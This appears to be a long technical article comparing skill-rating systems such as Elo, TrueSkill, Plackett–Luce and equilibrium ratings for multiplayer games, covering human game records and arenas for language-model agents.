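Log-likelihood also falls sharply when a system is overconfident, so a winner given a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers it by 6.9. It also works for results that record only the winner and not the order of the losers. Powell's Formula One test used it to compare the probabilities that systems gave the winners. Andrytsuliak and Martynyuk tune their multiplayer Elo by minimising the logistic loss, which is the log-likelihood of the pairwise results with its sign reversed. The tests on Halo 2 and Halite used the pair error, which measures only how well a system orders players, so a system with poor probabilities could still do well in them.

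### TrueSkill and Elo on Halo 2

Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on games from the beta test of Halo 2, an Xbox shooting game. Their Elo baseline assumed that performance follows a bell curve. It used a K-factor of 24 and the duelling heuristic, which averages a player's rating changes over all opponents. In free-for-all games with up to eight players, Elo put 32.14% of pairs of players in the wrong order and TrueSkill 30.82%. TrueSkill also had a lower error rate in two-player games (32.44% against 33.24%) and in games between two large teams. Elo's error rate was slightly lower in games between small teams.

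Weng and Lin, who reused this dataset, list 5,943 free-for-all games and 60,022 players, but the two figures must have been swapped. With eight places each, 5,943 games have room for only 47,544 players, even if nobody plays twice. Their test also covered 595,500 pairs of players, which would be about 100 per game, while eight players make only 28. The test therefore covered about 60,000 games among about 6,000 players.

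An error of 31% is hard to judge on its own. If a matchmaking system always pairs players 100 Elo points apart, the weaker one wins 36% of the games, so even perfect ratings would have an error of 36%. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the lowest achievable error could be as high as 50%. They therefore had each system select the 20% of games it rated as most closely matched, then tested the other system on those games. In free-for-all games, Elo mispredicted 38.30% of the pairs in TrueSkill's selection, and TrueSkill mispredicted 35.64% in Elo's. The gap of 2.7 points was twice as large as on the full set of games, which suggests that TrueSkill was better at recognising an even game.

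Much of TrueSkill's advantage probably came from learning faster. Graepel and Herbrich show that most Elo ratings in this record were still close to the starting value when TrueSkill's had spread out, though the two distributions began to look alike among players with at least 50 games. Elo learned slowly partly because of how the baseline was set up. By the over-counting calculation for equal players, the step per pair in an eight-player game should be $K/3$, but the duelling heuristic allows only $K/7$. Herbrich and colleagues also did not tune $K$ on Halo games, since they took 24 as a sound value from chess. Elo with larger steps might have closed part of the gap.

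### Weng and Lin's updates

Weng and Lin tested their formulas on the same games as TrueSkill and by the same scoring rules, which they checked with TrueSkill's developers. Their all-pairs version had a free-for-all error of 30.59%, slightly lower than TrueSkill's. Their Plackett–Luce version had an error of 31.74%. A version that compared each player only with those who finished directly above and below had an error of 32.40%, higher than plain Elo's.

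The difference between the all-pairs version and TrueSkill is too small to matter. When Weng and Lin ran the TrueSkill developers' code, its error was 30.74% instead of the published 30.82%, which removed about a third of the gap. The remaining gap is about 900 pairs out of 595,500. Among pairs from games whose players averaged five games or fewer, the all-pairs version had an error of 38.74% and TrueSkill 39.15%. In the same comparison for two-player games, TrueSkill had the lower error, 38.36% against 38.70%.

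The speed at which a system's uncertainty shrinks affected the results far more than the choice between these two systems. The all-pairs version with TrueSkill's bell curve got 44.65% of the free-for-all pairs wrong, but only 33.13% when its uncertainty shrank more slowly. Testing only the faster setting would have made the bell curve look like a poor choice.

### Haskin's Halite comparison

The bots in Haskin's comparison make a useful contrast with Halo players because their skill was fixed. His test used the same pair error, so the two sets of results can stand side by side, although their levels reflect how closely each service matched its players:

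| System | Halo 2 free-for-all | Halite |
|---|---|---|
| Elo with the duelling heuristic | 32.1% | not tested |
| TrueSkill | 30.8% | 44.7% |
| TrueSkill without skill drift | not tested | 44.2% |
| Weng–Lin, all pairs | 30.6% | 44.6% |
| Weng–Lin, Plackett–Luce | 31.7% | 45.8% |
| Plackett–Luce batch fit | not tested | 43.9% |

In both games, Weng and Lin's all-pairs version was level with TrueSkill and about a point better than their Plackett–Luce version.

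"Without skill drift" means that Haskin set $\tau$, the uncertainty that TrueSkill adds before every game, to zero. This suits bots that can't improve. He later repeated the test ten times, holding out a different tenth of the games each time. Across those tests, TrueSkill had an error of 44.45% with the default drift and 43.78% without drift, compared with 43.64% for the batch fit. Setting $\tau$ to zero thus closed most of the gap between TrueSkill and the batch fit.

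The lowest error, 44%, is close to a coin toss, mostly because the contest matched bots of similar strength. TrueSkill's error was 30% for pairs that included one of the ten best bots, 25% for pairs with one of the ten worst, and 45% for the 1,392 bots in the middle.

Haskin also removed 4,276 training games in which a bot had crashed or run out of time, which raised TrueSkill's error from 44.72% to 44.91% and lowered the batch fit's from 43.87% to 43.80%. So a reasonable choice about which games to keep can shift a result by as much as the gap between TrueSkill and the all-pairs formulas.

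### Games with dozens or thousands of players

TrueSkill's good results do not extend to very large fields. Ebtekar and Liu tested Nikolenko and Sirotkin's improved version of it on Codeforces programming contests, which average about 3,000 participants. It predicted 61.7% of pairs correctly, while Elo-MMR, Ebtekar and Liu's own system, predicted 78.6%. They suspect that TrueSkill's message passing breaks down when there are hundreds of different places. In their preliminary experiments, the two systems scored similarly when there were fewer than about 60 places.

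In 2020, Dehpanah and colleagues compared Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill on more than 100,000 solo matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds, a battle royale game with up to a hundred players per match. The best system depended on the measure used. The researchers recommended normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) because it distinguishes mistakes near the top of the ranking from those near the bottom.

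Their 2021 study used more than 25,000 matches of the same game between teams of two. It added a baseline, PreviousRank, which predicts that players will finish where they finished last time. Once most players in a match had a record, all three rating systems predicted about 2.5% of the exact places, with an average rank error of about 14.5. This was only slightly better than random guessing among 50 teams, which would get 2% of the places right with an average error of 16.7.

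The data gave them little chance to learn. The matches involved more than 825,000 different players, so the average player appeared in about three. The settings were also unsuitable:

- **Elo:** With $K = 10$ spread over all pairs, each winner among 50 equal teams gains about 0.1 points. Somebody who won a hundred matches in a row would rise from 1500 to about 1510. The expected scores hardly change, and the rating is almost a running total of places that ignores the opposition.
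- **TrueSkill:** Dehpanah and colleagues report $\tau = 0.833$, while the standard value is 0.083. If they really ran the system with that number, an even game between two settled players would move each rating by about 40 Elo points instead of 4.

The second setting may explain an odd result. Among players with more than 100 matches, TrueSkill was the only one of the three systems whose rank error fell over time, but its NDCG fell below PreviousRank's. Dehpanah and colleagues treat this as a failure of NDCG. But ratings that swing by 40 points per game would also misplace strong players, in which case the drop in NDCG would correctly reflect those errors.

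The study's case for NDCG is weakened because it judges each measure partly by whether it shows the expected result, that rating systems beat the baseline and improve with experience. For the 1,000 highest-rated players, accuracy, rank error and Kendall's tau did not separate the rating systems from the PreviousRank baseline, while NDCG showed the rating systems clearly ahead. That could mean that NDCG is more sensitive, or that the systems were better only at predicting the top places. A better reason to use NDCG is that its formula gives the most weight to the first few places, which matter most on a leaderboard.

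### A test without a second place

All of these comparisons score a full finishing order, which many games don't really have. In 2024, researchers tested free-for-all rating methods in simulation and in a live matchmaking system that had hosted more than 135,000 games. They found that the common practice of splitting a game into two-player matches leads ratings to the correct values. A method that gives no credit for second place moved players to the right level at least as fast as the most popular alternative, under which runners-up gain many rating points.

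A simulation can measure learning speed directly because the simulator sets each player's true skill. In a live system, nobody knows the true skills, and the ratings also decide who plays whom, so it is harder to tell whether a rating has converged. The finding can't be ranked alongside the Halo and Halite figures because those measure pair error. The simulation is still the most relevant of these tests for Catan, since its result suggests that dropping the runner-up's reward need not slow learning.

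### Why a result may not carry to another game

Luck limits how well any system can predict results. According to *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (2025), Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill all infer skill less accurately when chance strongly affects the outcome. The choice of system can also matter very little. When Ebtekar and Liu rated text-generating bots whose Reddit posts competed for users' votes, about 20 bots at a time, all five systems they tested predicted between 61.4% and 61.6% of pairs correctly.

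Differences also shrink when data are plentiful. In Ebtekar and Liu's artificial contests, where 10,000 players entered every round, all five systems predicted between 81.3% and 81.7% correctly. Artificial data also tend to suit the model that produced them. *On rankings in multiplayer games* (2026), which proposes a method for the card game Whist, tests it on random four-player games drawn from its own model, nine-tenths of them two against two and the rest one against three. This kind of test can show that a method recovers the players' strengths when its assumptions hold, but checking those assumptions requires real games.

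The best system also depends on the player population. Systems that learn quickly have an advantage where newcomers keep arriving, as in Halo, while batch fits have an advantage where skill is fixed, as in Halite. Tight matchmaking raises every system's error, so error rates of 31% in Halo and 44% in Halite do not mean that Halo is more predictable. Scoring rules also differ between papers, since Weng and Lin leave out tied pairs while Ebtekar and Liu count a tie as a correct prediction.

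Across the tests with up to eight players, sensible systems differ by only one or two percentage points of pair error. In the Halo free-for-all games, Elo achieved 93% of TrueSkill's improvement over a coin toss. A small club can't detect such gaps from its own results. Over Narula's 80 Catan games, the share of winners predicted correctly has a standard error of about 5 points, and over 500 games it is still about 2. Comparing two systems on the same games helps somewhat, and scoring by log-likelihood helps more, because it gives a near miss more credit than a confident mistake.

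## What a single rating per player cannot show

The systems in those tests all reduce a player's strength to one number, with or without an error bar, and predict results from the gaps between the numbers. If A's rating is above B's and B's is above C's, the prediction has to favour A over C. In some games, A may not be the favourite against C even though A is favoured over B and B over C. Games with three or more players have further problems.

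### Cycles

Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Results that form a cycle like this are called intransitive. Elo gives all three the same rating and so predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, although the winner is certain whenever two different moves meet.

A cycle can also hide behind ratings that look perfectly ordinary. For a given set of matches, a batch fit depends only on how many each player won, as Balduzzi and colleagues prove, so tables with the same totals produce the same ratings. Suppose A, B and C play 100 games against each other:

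| | Orderly results | Cyclic results |
|---|---|---|
| A's wins against B | 64 | 95 |
| B's wins against C | 64 | 95 |
| A's wins against C | 76 | 45 |
| Total wins for A, B and C | 140, 100, 60 | 140, 100, 60 |

Both columns give A, B and C ratings of 1600, 1500 and 1400. In the first column, these ratings predict every pairing correctly. In the second, they make A a 76% favourite against C, but C actually wins 55% of the games between them.

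Ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that A's odds of beating C equal A's odds of beating B times B's odds of beating C. Balduzzi and colleagues found that Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs made one version of AlphaGo a 59% favourite against another version that beat it 70% of the time.

Establishing that a cycle is real takes many games. If three equal players all play each other once, a cycle appears by chance a quarter of the time. *Game Arena* (2026) compared AI models over 31,472 games of Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers. The full head-to-head results put the models in a strict order, but random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average. Real cycles do seem to occur in sport. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) examined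 several seasons of a 30-team league and found that a substantial fraction of the teams belonged to cycles.

### Ratings that depend on the schedule

When results are cyclic, the ratings also depend on who plays whom. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that if no set of Elo ratings fits the true win probabilities, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

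The proof uses schedules in which some pairs never meet. Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this if the favourite in each pairing wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points. If rock never plays paper, rock settles 191 points above scissors, and scissors 191 above paper. Rock's predicted chance against paper is then 90%, but its true chance is 25%. If rock never plays scissors instead, scissors settles 382 points above rock, although rock usually beats it.

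Less extreme schedules have smaller effects. If all three pairs meet but rock and scissors play each other twice as often as the other pairs, rock ends up 35 points above paper and 70 above scissors. The three ratings match only when every pair meets equally often.

Each fixed schedule that connects all the players leads to exactly one set of final ratings, so a leaderboard can be stable even though a different schedule could have produced different ratings. Matchmaking complicates this by changing the schedule whenever the ratings change. Players who choose their own opponents can also raise their ratings by picking opponents whose styles they beat.

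### A copy joins the table

A third player can make the model's predictions wrong even when no cycle exists. Suppose A and B are equally strong and an identical copy of B joins them. The Plackett–Luce model gives each of the three a one-third chance of winning, which is right if their performances vary independently. But if B and its copy always perform alike, as two copies of a computer program might, A either beats both or loses to both. A then wins half the games, and B and its copy win a quarter each.

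No single rating for A fits all of these results. The multinomial Elo update would put A 120 points above the copies because A wins three-player games twice as often as either copy, but A and B are equal in two-player games. Rating all pairs keeps the three ratings equal, since A finishes ahead of each copy half the time, but equal ratings predict that A wins only a third of the three-player games.

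People are rarely exact copies of each other, but players with similar strategies could have a weaker version of the same effect. The effect could also be stronger if two Catan players need the same scarce resource and get in each other's way.

Adding copies of a player distorts pairwise ratings too. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, the close games against B dominate the fit, and Elo gives A only a 63% chance of beating C.

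### Kingmakers and partners

In a game with three or more players, a player who can't win may still decide who does by choosing whom to attack or trade with. Board gamers call this kingmaking, and it can't happen with only two players.

Suppose A, B and C are equally skilled, but C favours B whenever C can no longer win. If this turns half of A's wins into wins for B, then A wins one game in six, B wins three and C still wins two. The multinomial update would settle with B rated 191 points above A. If a stranger with no favourite replaces C, A and B have equal chances again. The 191-point gap came from C's favouritism, so it would mislead anyone who used it to predict B's games against other players.

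Deliberate collusion also yields more rating points in games with more players. In a two-player game, all the points come from the friend who loses on purpose, and each win earns fewer as that friend's rating falls. At the even table, the winner's 24 points come equally from the three losers, so if one of them was helping the winner, the other two still supplied 16 points.

Seating players at random from a large pool reduces both problems, because friends seldom meet and everyone faces a similar mix of opponents. This doesn't help a club whose members always play in the same groups. In Diplomacy, persuading others to ally with you is part of the skill, so a rating should reward it, but a player who relies on one loyal partner will get a higher rating than they would earn among strangers.

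### Unequal roles

Some games give players different starting positions. Terra Mystica has 14 factions in its base game and six more in an expansion, with different powers and costs. If a faction wins often, it may be strong, or good players may prefer it. Likewise, a player who wins often may be skilled or may play strong factions.

The Terra Mystica site deals with this by rating the factions as well as the players. It adds the two ratings together before applying the pairwise formula:

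$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\left[(R_{\text{opp}} + F_{\text{opp}}) - (R + F)\right]/400}}$$

Here $F$ is the faction's rating. The result of a game changes both the player's rating and the faction's. Suppose two players rated 1500 meet, one with a faction worth +50 and the other with a faction worth −50. The first has an expected score of 0.64, so with $K = 32$ a win would gain that player 11.5 points, while a win for the second would gain 20.5. This rewards people for choosing weak factions, which was one of the operator's aims. If a player drops out, only the player's rating falls, because the faction did not cause it.

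Faction ratings lowered the squared error on the operator's test games from 6612 to 6471. Guessing 50% for every pairing gives an error of 7386. Rating each faction separately on each of three maps lowered the error further, to 6437, but this requires 60 faction ratings, which the operator thought would be awkward to display.

The same method works for seats, such as the first turn in a board game, and for the multinomial update, where $R + F$ replaces $R$ in each player's strength. The method assumes that a role helps every player equally, so it cannot represent a player who is unusually strong with one faction but average with the rest. A tournament doesn't need role ratings if everyone plays each role equally often, but that takes more games.

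### Several numbers per player

Multi-dimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, can represent a cycle. In its simplest form each player has a rating $R$ and two further numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the prediction is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \alpha(R_i - R_j) + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

with $\alpha = \ln(10)/400$ as before. Swapping the two players reverses the sign of $z$, so their chances still add up to 1. One can picture $(x, y)$ as an arrow. If rock, scissors and paper have equal ratings and arrows 1.13 units long that point 120 degrees apart, the formula gives each its 75% win rate over the next one in the cycle.

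For three of the Go programs that beat one another in a cycle, this version predicted the favourite correctly in all three pairings, while Elo got two wrong. The comparison used the same win table that the ratings were fitted to, which favours the model with more adjustable parameters.

*A Practical Guide to the Multi-Dimensional Elo Rating System* (2026) reports that the system has routinely done worse than plain Elo in later use. It attributes this to the update rule, in which the size of each step depends on the length of the opponent's arrow, so long arrows can grow without limit and short ones can shrink to nothing. In one simulation with a large step size, a player who won 60% of games ended up with a predicted 50% chance of winning because both arrows had shrunk towards zero.

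The guide's revision divides each step by the combined length of the two arrows. It also starts players at random values, because arrows that all start the same can never spread out enough to fit more complicated cycles. The revised system took about 1,000 games to recover a three-player cycle in which each favourite wins 80% of the time. The repair therefore works on a toy problem, but this test does not show that it beats Elo on real game records.

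Rotating all the arrows together changes no prediction, so a player's $x$ and $y$ mean nothing by themselves, and two runs on the same games can produce different values. Estimating more numbers per player also takes more games. Like other pairwise systems, this one needs a further assumption to predict a four-player game.

### Ratings from an equilibrium

A different approach keeps one number per player but changes the opponents it is measured against. It uses an imaginary game in which two people each pick an agent, human or program, from the pool, and the two agents then play each other. If the agents are rock, paper and scissors, the best plan is to pick each with probability one-third, because any other mix loses to something. When both people do this, neither can gain by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues rate each agent by its average log-odds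 of winning against the equilibrium mix, and call this Nash averaging.

Adding a copy of a player doesn't change ratings that are averaged over the equilibrium. If a second paper joins a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the favourite wins each matchup 99% of the time, the equilibrium splits paper's one-third weight between the two copies. Each opponent still faces paper a third of the time, so all the ratings stay at zero. A plain average of the log-odds would put scissors about 400 Elo points above rock, only because scissors now has two papers to beat.

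One weakness is that the ratings can jump when a single matchup changes slightly. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C has a tiny edge over A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If A has the tiny edge instead, A beats everybody, the equilibrium consists of A alone, and B's rating drops by about 260 Elo points even though B's own results haven't changed.

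With more than two seats, Nash equilibria are hard to compute, and a game can have many of them. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* therefore uses a looser kind of equilibrium, the coarse correlated equilibrium. It assigns a probability to every possible line-up so that no seat could raise its average payoff by committing to one agent in advance. Many equilibria meet this condition, and the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across line-ups. An agent's rating is its average payoff in the line-ups that include it, weighted by these probabilities.

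This method gives agents in a cycle equal ratings, even if the cycle is lopsided. In the 2018/19 Premier League, Chelsea had better results against Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace against Leicester, and Leicester against Chelsea. The method rated these three clubs level with Manchester City, although Crystal Palace and Leicester were in the middle of the table. Clubs meet only twice a season, so a couple of upsets can produce equal ratings like these.

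The method loses its protection against copies when there are more than two players, since adding a copy changes which equilibrium is the most even. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one agent A and nine identical copies of B. The usual measure of evenness favours a mix that is 90% B, while the paper's replacement measure accounts for the copies and favours half A and half B. The paper applies this measure to AI chat models in a three-player game, in which one player picks a question and the other two pick models to answer it. In its simulation, developers who tried to raise their Elo ratings made models that specialised in whichever skill the questions over-represented, while under equilibrium ratings the models kept a variety of skills.

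*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rates an agent by how much a seat would gain, on average, by switching to it from an equilibrium, without having to choose a single equilibrium. In equilibrium no such gain is above zero. The method makes the largest gain as small as possible, fixes it, then repeats this for the next largest until every agent has a rating. A copy has the same gain as the original, and repeating a number in a list doesn't change the list's maximum, so adding copies doesn't change any rating. Marris and colleagues present this as the first such guarantee for games with any number of players.

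All these methods need the average result of every line-up. Eight agents in four seats make 4,096 line-ups, which is manageable for programs that can play continuously. The 52,958 people in a record of Diplomacy games could fill the game's seven seats in more than $10^{33}$ ways. Equilibrium ratings therefore suit small pools of AI agents much better than websites for human players.

### Rankings by vote

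Voting methods need far less data. Lanctot and colleagues treat each game as a voter whose ballot is the finishing order, then apply a voting rule to the ballots. Some voting rules, such as ranked pairs, handle cycles directly. Ranked pairs sorts the head-to-head results by margin and accepts them from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. If rock beats scissors 70–30, scissors beats paper 65–35 and paper beats rock 55–45, the rule accepts the first two results and ranks rock first, scissors second and paper third.

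Ranked pairs also resists copies, because a copy has the same margins against everybody else as the original. The Borda count doesn't, because it awards a point for every player beaten, and each extra copy of a weak player gives more points to the players who usually beat it.

Lanctot and colleagues tested ranking methods on Diplomacy, a game full of alliances. They computed rankings from about 28,000 of 31,049 webDiplomacy games and compared these with the finishing orders in the other 3,000, repeating this over 50 random splits. Copeland's method, which ranks players by how many others they beat more often than they lose to, had the lowest error. It did significantly better than Elo applied to every pair of players in a game, while the Borda count did significantly worse than Elo.

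The average player appeared in only about four games, so the result may be weak evidence about alliances. Under Copeland's method, a player who has won most of many games can outscore more opponents than a player with a single win, so the method may have benefited from ranking experienced players higher. Unlike ranked pairs, Copeland's method is also vulnerable to copies of a player.

A more basic limitation of rankings by vote is that they give an order but no distances. They don't show whether first place is far ahead of second, or how likely either is to win the next game, which a rating site needs to know for matchmaking.

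Elo often ranks players well despite its faults. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods approach the correct ranking as results come in. Elo was consistently reliable. A newer voting-based method was about as good on artificial data and significantly better on results from Atari games. These tests compared pairs of agents across many tasks, so they don't cover kingmaking or copies at one table. A site can look for those problems in its own game records by comparing predicted and actual wins for each pair of players who often share a table.

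## Ranking AI agents in multiplayer games

Ranking AI agents allows far more control than ranking people on a board-game site. People improve with practice, choose when to play and never meet exactly the same position twice. A saved agent's skill stays the same, and a program can deal the same cards again with the agents in different seats. But agents fail in ways that people seldom do, by crashing, answering in the wrong format or attempting illegal moves.

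### Running ratings for players that don't change

A batch fit suits agents that cannot change, because Elo and TrueSkill would give their older results less weight for no good reason.

Most arenas of 2025 and 2026 nevertheless updated ratings game by game. The largest was MindGames, a competition for language-model agents at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. *MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games under TrueSkill. During the first stage, from July to October, running ratings made sense because teams kept uploading new versions and the server needed current ratings to find opponents. For the final stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset all ratings and counted only the 4,264 new games. Although the agents could no longer change, the organisers still ranked them with TrueSkill, so the final ranking depends partly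 on the order of the games.

Agents change while they are learning, so a running rating such as Elo is well suited to monitoring their progress and selecting opponents. Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, where they train programs to decide when a car should stop for tyres and how it should use its energy. After training, the best agents race one another, two cars at a time, until their ratings converge. A batch fit would suit this second stage better.

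Even a frozen agent can adapt within a match. In the poker games on *Game Arena*, a platform run by Kaggle and Google DeepMind for matches between language models, each model sees the full history of up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent. Ten models played 900,000 hands, but hands from the same 100-hand session are not independent, so the developers calculate uncertainty by resampling the 9,000 sessions rather than individual hands.

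Frozen agents can also provide a fixed rating scale. Wang and colleagues released a reference set of strong MindGames entries whose ratings never change. A new agent plays 198 games against them, and only its own rating is updated. Similarly, when Plomecka and colleagues refresh their ranking across ten *Game Arena* games, they hold the average rating of unchanged models constant so that new entrants can't shift the scale.

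Weak reference opponents can also distort ratings. In the first stage of MindGames, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating the organisers' always-available baseline programs. Such wins should add almost nothing to an agent's rating once the baseline's rating is accurate, so the baselines were probably overrated or had a weakness that particular agents could exploit. In the final stage, the organisers held the baselines' ratings constant and mostly matched the teams' agents with one another.

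Ratings from different pools still cannot be compared. In Secret Mafia, one of the four MindGames games, the best agent in the division for small models was rated 27.2 and won 73% of its games. The best agent in the unrestricted division won 83% but was rated only 13.9, below the starting rating of 25. The two agents had faced different opponents, some of them with fixed ratings, so we cannot tell from these numbers which was stronger.

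### Seats, mirrored deals and copies

Replaying a game with the seats swapped removes much of the luck. In *Game Arena* chess, each pair of models plays 20 games with each colour. In poker, the program shuffles the decks for a 100-hand session in advance and runs the session twice, giving each model the other's cards the second time. Some luck remains because the betting differs between the two runs.

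With four players, a full rotation takes four games if each agent is to hold each seat and hand once. Covering every seating order takes 24. Eight players have 40,320 possible orders, so an organiser has to balance the seats that matter most and randomise the rest. The MindGames reference schedule does this for a new agent:

| Game | Players | Schedule for the new agent | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
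| Colonel Blotto | 2 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats | 30 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 orders × 2 repeats | 36 |
| Codenames | 4 | 4 roles × 3 teammates × 3 repeats | 36 |
| Secret Mafia | 6 | 4 choices of duplicated opponent × 6 seats × 4 repeats | 96 |

Balance does not make up for a small sample. The margin of error on a 50% win rate is about 18 percentage points after 30 games and 10 points after 96.

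Secret Mafia seats six players, but its reference set has only four agents, so one opponent must be duplicated to fill the game with a newcomer. Filling seats with copies is an old technique. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm tested their six-player poker program Pluribus with one copy against five professionals and with five copies against one professional. At about the same time, developers of Diplomacy programs had one agent play one of the seven powers and copies of a rival play the other six.

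This design reduces a seven-player game to a comparison of two agents. If they are equally good, the lone agent should win one game in seven, or 14.3%, counting a shared win as a fraction. Suppose it wins 25%. Under the Plackett–Luce model its strength $\gamma$, relative to each copy, satisfies

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + 6} = \frac{1}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \gamma = 2$$

which is a lead of 120 Elo points. The same model predicts that a lone rival among six copies of the stronger agent wins 1 game in 13, or 7.7%. Running the experiment in both directions tests that prediction. In Diplomacy it may fail, because copies of one program share habits and may find it easier to cooperate with one another. If each agent wins less than 14.3% when it is alone, no pair of ratings can describe both results.

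*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, 2026) tested language models in a four-player card game of auctions and bluffing, and found that results depended on how many copies of each opponent were at the table. Each model played against three rule-based programs, in seven combinations with four games per combination. The hardest combinations included two copies of TrackerAgent, which remembers every card and payment it has seen, and only Gemini 3 Flash won a majority of its games against them. Nearly every model did better against combinations with two copies of the weakest program. A win rate against rule-based programs therefore means little unless the line-up is known.

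Müller and Müller suspect that the order of the deck matters more than the seat, because an agent's scores vary widely from game to game. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6,232 points with a standard deviation of 4,026. But they compare this spread in points with differences in win rate between seats, which are on another scale. Replaying each shuffled deck with the agents rotated through the seats would show which matters more.

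### What an illegal move costs

When a person tries an illegal move in a board game, the others point it out and play continues. An arena for agents needs a fixed rule, and the rule can affect the ranking as much as the rating formula does:

| Game | Consequence of an invalid action |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, *MINDGAMES* | The program replaces it with "cooperate" |
| Colonel Blotto, *MINDGAMES* | Two in a row lose the game |
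| Codenames, *MINDGAMES* | An illegal clue loses the game at once |
| Secret Mafia, *MINDGAMES* | Two invalid votes in a row remove the player; the program silently corrects other errors |
| Chess, *Game Arena* | The fourth failed attempt at a move loses the game |
| Poker, *Game Arena* | The second illegal action becomes a check or a fold |
| Werewolf, *Game Arena* | After several retries, the model loses its turn |
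| Cattle Trade, Müller and Müller | The program corrects or retries most errors; bidding more than one owns brings a penalty within the game |

The Prisoner's Dilemma games in MindGames had an error rate of zero only because every unusable answer was counted as cooperation. An agent that failed to give usable answers therefore always cooperated, which any opponent could exploit, and its rating measured that strategy.

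Secret Mafia had the opposite problem. Two of its six players are secretly mafia and eliminate others at night, and during the day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. Of the 882 games in the final stage, 444 (50.3%) contained at least one error. Most errors were invalid moves, and in 45 games a player tried to protect someone who was already out. Games cut short by a forfeit lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the normal 8 to 12, so players had little chance to deceive or detect anyone.

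In the division for small models, almost every game contained an error. These are its five highest-ranked agents:

| Agent | TrueSkill rating | Wins | Games | Games with an error of its own | Games ended by another player's forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | 27.2 | 73.1% | 130 | 4 | 61 |
| Tungsten | 23.8 | 64.4% | 132 | 10 | 63 |
| Odyssean | 18.4 | 46.2% | 106 | 0 | 46 |
| Revac | 12.5 | 48.4% | 122 | 11 | 58 |
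| Phoenix | 6.1 | 13.6% | 132 | 111 | 53 |

One agent, Phoenix, explains much of this. The division's seven ranked agents filled 798 seats in total, enough for 133 six-player games. Phoenix played in 132 games and made errors in 111 of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mostly reflects how well agents survived other players' errors. The table supports this conclusion for the gap between Phoenix and the rest, but less clearly for the order of the top four. Another player's forfeit ended a similar share of games for all four (43% to 48%), yet their win rates ranged from 46% to 73%. The only one of the four that made no errors came third. Each of the top agents had only one clean game, which is too few to check the order.

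Forfeits distort skill estimates even when the rating formula is sound. If four agents play equally well but one of them, D, crashes and loses in half of its games, D wins 12.5% of all games and the others win 29.2% each. Under multinomial Elo updates, D's rating therefore settles 147 points below theirs. This rating correctly predicts D's results but understates how well D plays when it doesn't crash.

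Crashes also shrink the measured rating gaps between other agents. Suppose that in two-player games, when D works, A beats it 90% of the time and B beats it 50% of the time. Based on these games alone, A is 382 points stronger than B. If D crashes in half of its games, the win rates rise to 95% and 75%, and A's apparent lead falls to 321 points.

An organiser who cares about reliability can leave forfeits in the main rating, but should also publish a rating from clean games only and the number of forfeits behind each rating. Wang and colleagues propose that readers treat a leaderboard as a measure of robustness if more than about 30% of games contain an error and the typical failed game stops before half its expected length. Codenames also exceeded the 30% limit, with illegal clues in 38.6% of final-stage games. Its error rate had been 85.4% in the first stage, so teams can fix many errors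 when a rule clearly punishes them.

### Finishing places or points

Cattle Trade produces a numerical score as well as a winner. Players collect sets of four animal cards, and the final score is the total value of the completed sets multiplied by their number. Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven language models and three rule-based programs, and ranked the agents by TrueSkill on 98 of them:

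| Agent | TrueSkill mean ± 3σ | Wins | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 ± 3.3 | 72.9% | 5,250 |
| TrackerAgent | 28.7 ± 3.6 | 53.6% | 3,550 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 ± 2.9 | 44.9% | 3,930 |

TrackerAgent ranks above Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite despite a lower median score. This can happen because TrueSkill uses only the order in which players finish, not their scores or margins of victory. Whether that is a fault depends on the players' goals. The models were instructed first to win and then to "maximize your expected score". These aims can conflict, since a player who is behind may need a gamble that lowers its expected score but raises its chance of winning, so ranking by finishing place is fair only to agents that know they should take the gamble.

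The order of TrackerAgent and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is uncertain. If the errors are independent, TrackerAgent's lead of 0.7 points gives it about a 67% chance of being the better agent. Their win rates also come from games against different mixes of opponents. TrackerAgent won 15 of 28 games (53.6%), always against the two other programs and one language model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 22 of 49 games, most of them against other language models. Only the 28 games that mixed programs with language models connect the two groups' ratings.

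Some agent tasks have no winner, so using a rating system requires defining one. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), five agents manage private calendars and negotiate a series of three-agent meetings. A meeting succeeds only if all three agents write it into the same slot, so the task is cooperative and each agent's success depends on its partners. The public leaderboard nevertheless uses OpenSkill, which treats agents in the same game as competitors.

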